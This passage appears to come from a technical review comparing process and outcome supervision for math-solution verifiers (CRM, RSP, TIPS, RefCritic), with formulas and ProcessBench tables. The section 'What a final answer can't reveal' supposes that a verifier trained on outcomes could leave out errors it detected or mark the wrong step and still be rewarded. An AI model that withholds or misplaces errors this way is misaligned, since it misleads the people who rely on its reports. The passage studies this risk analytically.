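Training raises S for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for the others. But if h is 0.9 at step 3 of Tim's solution and 0 elsewhere, S is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if the 0.9 is at step 2. The outcome label can't distinguish between the two. CRM therefore also trains on the position z of the first wrong step, with the loss

−log[h_z × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − h_(z−1))]

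With z at 3, the correct placement has a loss of 0.11, while the incorrect one has an infinite loss because h₃ is 0.

CRM therefore combines outcome and process supervision, and the position labels help even with selecting answers. When CRM chose among 128 answers to each MATH500 problem, its accuracy was 38.2% without position labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues did not test CRM on ProcessBench.

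CRM assumes that a solution never recovers from an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (RSP) removes this assumption by estimating two probabilities for each step: a break probability a_t, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability b_t, that it fixes an earlier error. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t,

g_t = g_(t−1) × (1 − a_t) + (1 − g_(t−1)) × b_t

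In the solution about sharing pencils, an early step gives the largest remainder as 1 and a later step corrects it to 2. If g starts at 1 and the early step has a break probability of 0.9, g falls to 0.1. If the later step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, g rises to about 0.82. The model can therefore mark the early step as wrong and still predict a correct final answer.

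RSP learns from outcome labels and from a fifth of PRM800K's human step labels. The researchers also trained versions with only one kind of label, all on Qwen3-4B.

| Labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Outcome labels alone were almost enough for selection, but locating errors also required step labels. More outcome data didn't remove that need, since raising the ratio of outcome to step examples from 1:1 to 9:1 left the ProcessBench score roughly unchanged.

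### Do step labels still work best?

The strongest evidence for step labels in the RSP study is the 70.5 that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored on ProcessBench, the best result in that comparison. This discriminative model learned from a large set of step labels. The researchers conclude that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors. But their table includes only discriminative models, and the results look different when models that write their reasoning are included.

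| Method and base model | Labels | Written reasoning | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes | Yes | 85.2 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcomes | Yes | 77.7 |
| RefCritic, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Outcomes, after imitating a 32B critic | Yes | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps, on a large scale | No | 70.5 |
| RefCritic, Qwen2.5-14B | Outcomes, after imitating a 32B critic | Yes | 68.0 |
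| RSP, Qwen3-4B | Outcomes and some steps | No | 65.8 |
| RSP, Qwen3-4B | Outcomes | No | 56.2 |
| CRM, extended by the RSP researchers, Qwen3-4B | Outcomes and some steps | No | 46.3 |
| LCA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcomes | No | 40.2 |

The studies used different training data, so small gaps between their results mean little. Still, step labels seem necessary mainly for models that score steps without writing out their reasoning, and the best evaluator in the table was trained without them.

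### What a final answer can't reveal

Some errors don't change the outcome label, such as the two wrong prices that cancel out in one version of Tim's solution. A verifier that detects them and answers "No" gets no reward.

TIPS could avoid this by marking a price as wrong while still predicting a correct outcome. But it would get the same reward for marking every step as correct, so the reward gives it no incentive to report the error.

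Outcome labels also can't show whether the verifier has located the error correctly. A version of TIPS that always marked the step after the real error could earn the same rewards. This most likely doesn't happen because the base model can already recognize many mistakes, and looking for real mistakes is a good way to predict the outcome. Both TIPS models scored above 60 before training. Outcome labels can improve a model's ability to find errors, but these experiments don't show that they can create that ability.

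### Why the 2024 models are poorly suited to locating errors

Prometheus 2, CLoud and GenRM are poorly suited to locating errors, probably more because they learn by imitation than because of outcome labels. RefCritic and ThinkPRM both have versions built on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which scored 68.8 on ProcessBench with only a prompt. ThinkPRM, which was trained to imitate critiques checked against step labels, scored 63.3 when Tang and colleagues tested it. RefCritic, which was trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on outcomes, scored 77.1. An unfamiliar test procedure may have lowered ThinkPRM's score, but Fan and colleagues measured an even lower one, 59.1.

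The base models matter at least as much. With only a prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 11.1 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 49.7. Even after full training, the Qwen version of RefCritic did no better than the untrained R1 model. The 2024 evaluators started from older models like Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning has few good critiques to reinforce when a model rarely finds an error.

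Short critiques probably contribute too, but RefCritic's results don't show how much, because its critiques also improved in other ways as they grew longer during training. The Hard2Verify results are clearer, because the same model, gpt-oss-120B, labelled steps much more accurately when it reasoned for longer.

Output format is the easiest obstacle to remove. RefCritic uses a second model to extract the faulty step, and TIPS prompts for step marks. Either approach might work for GenRM, but it would probably help less with Prometheus 2 and CLoud.

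GenRM's labels probably did little harm, because few GSM8K solutions reach the right answer through wrong steps. But Prometheus 2 and CLoud learned from grades and preferences that also reflect qualities such as clarity, relevance and concision. A wrong step may not change such a label at all, in which case even a better training method would do little to favour critiques that find the error.
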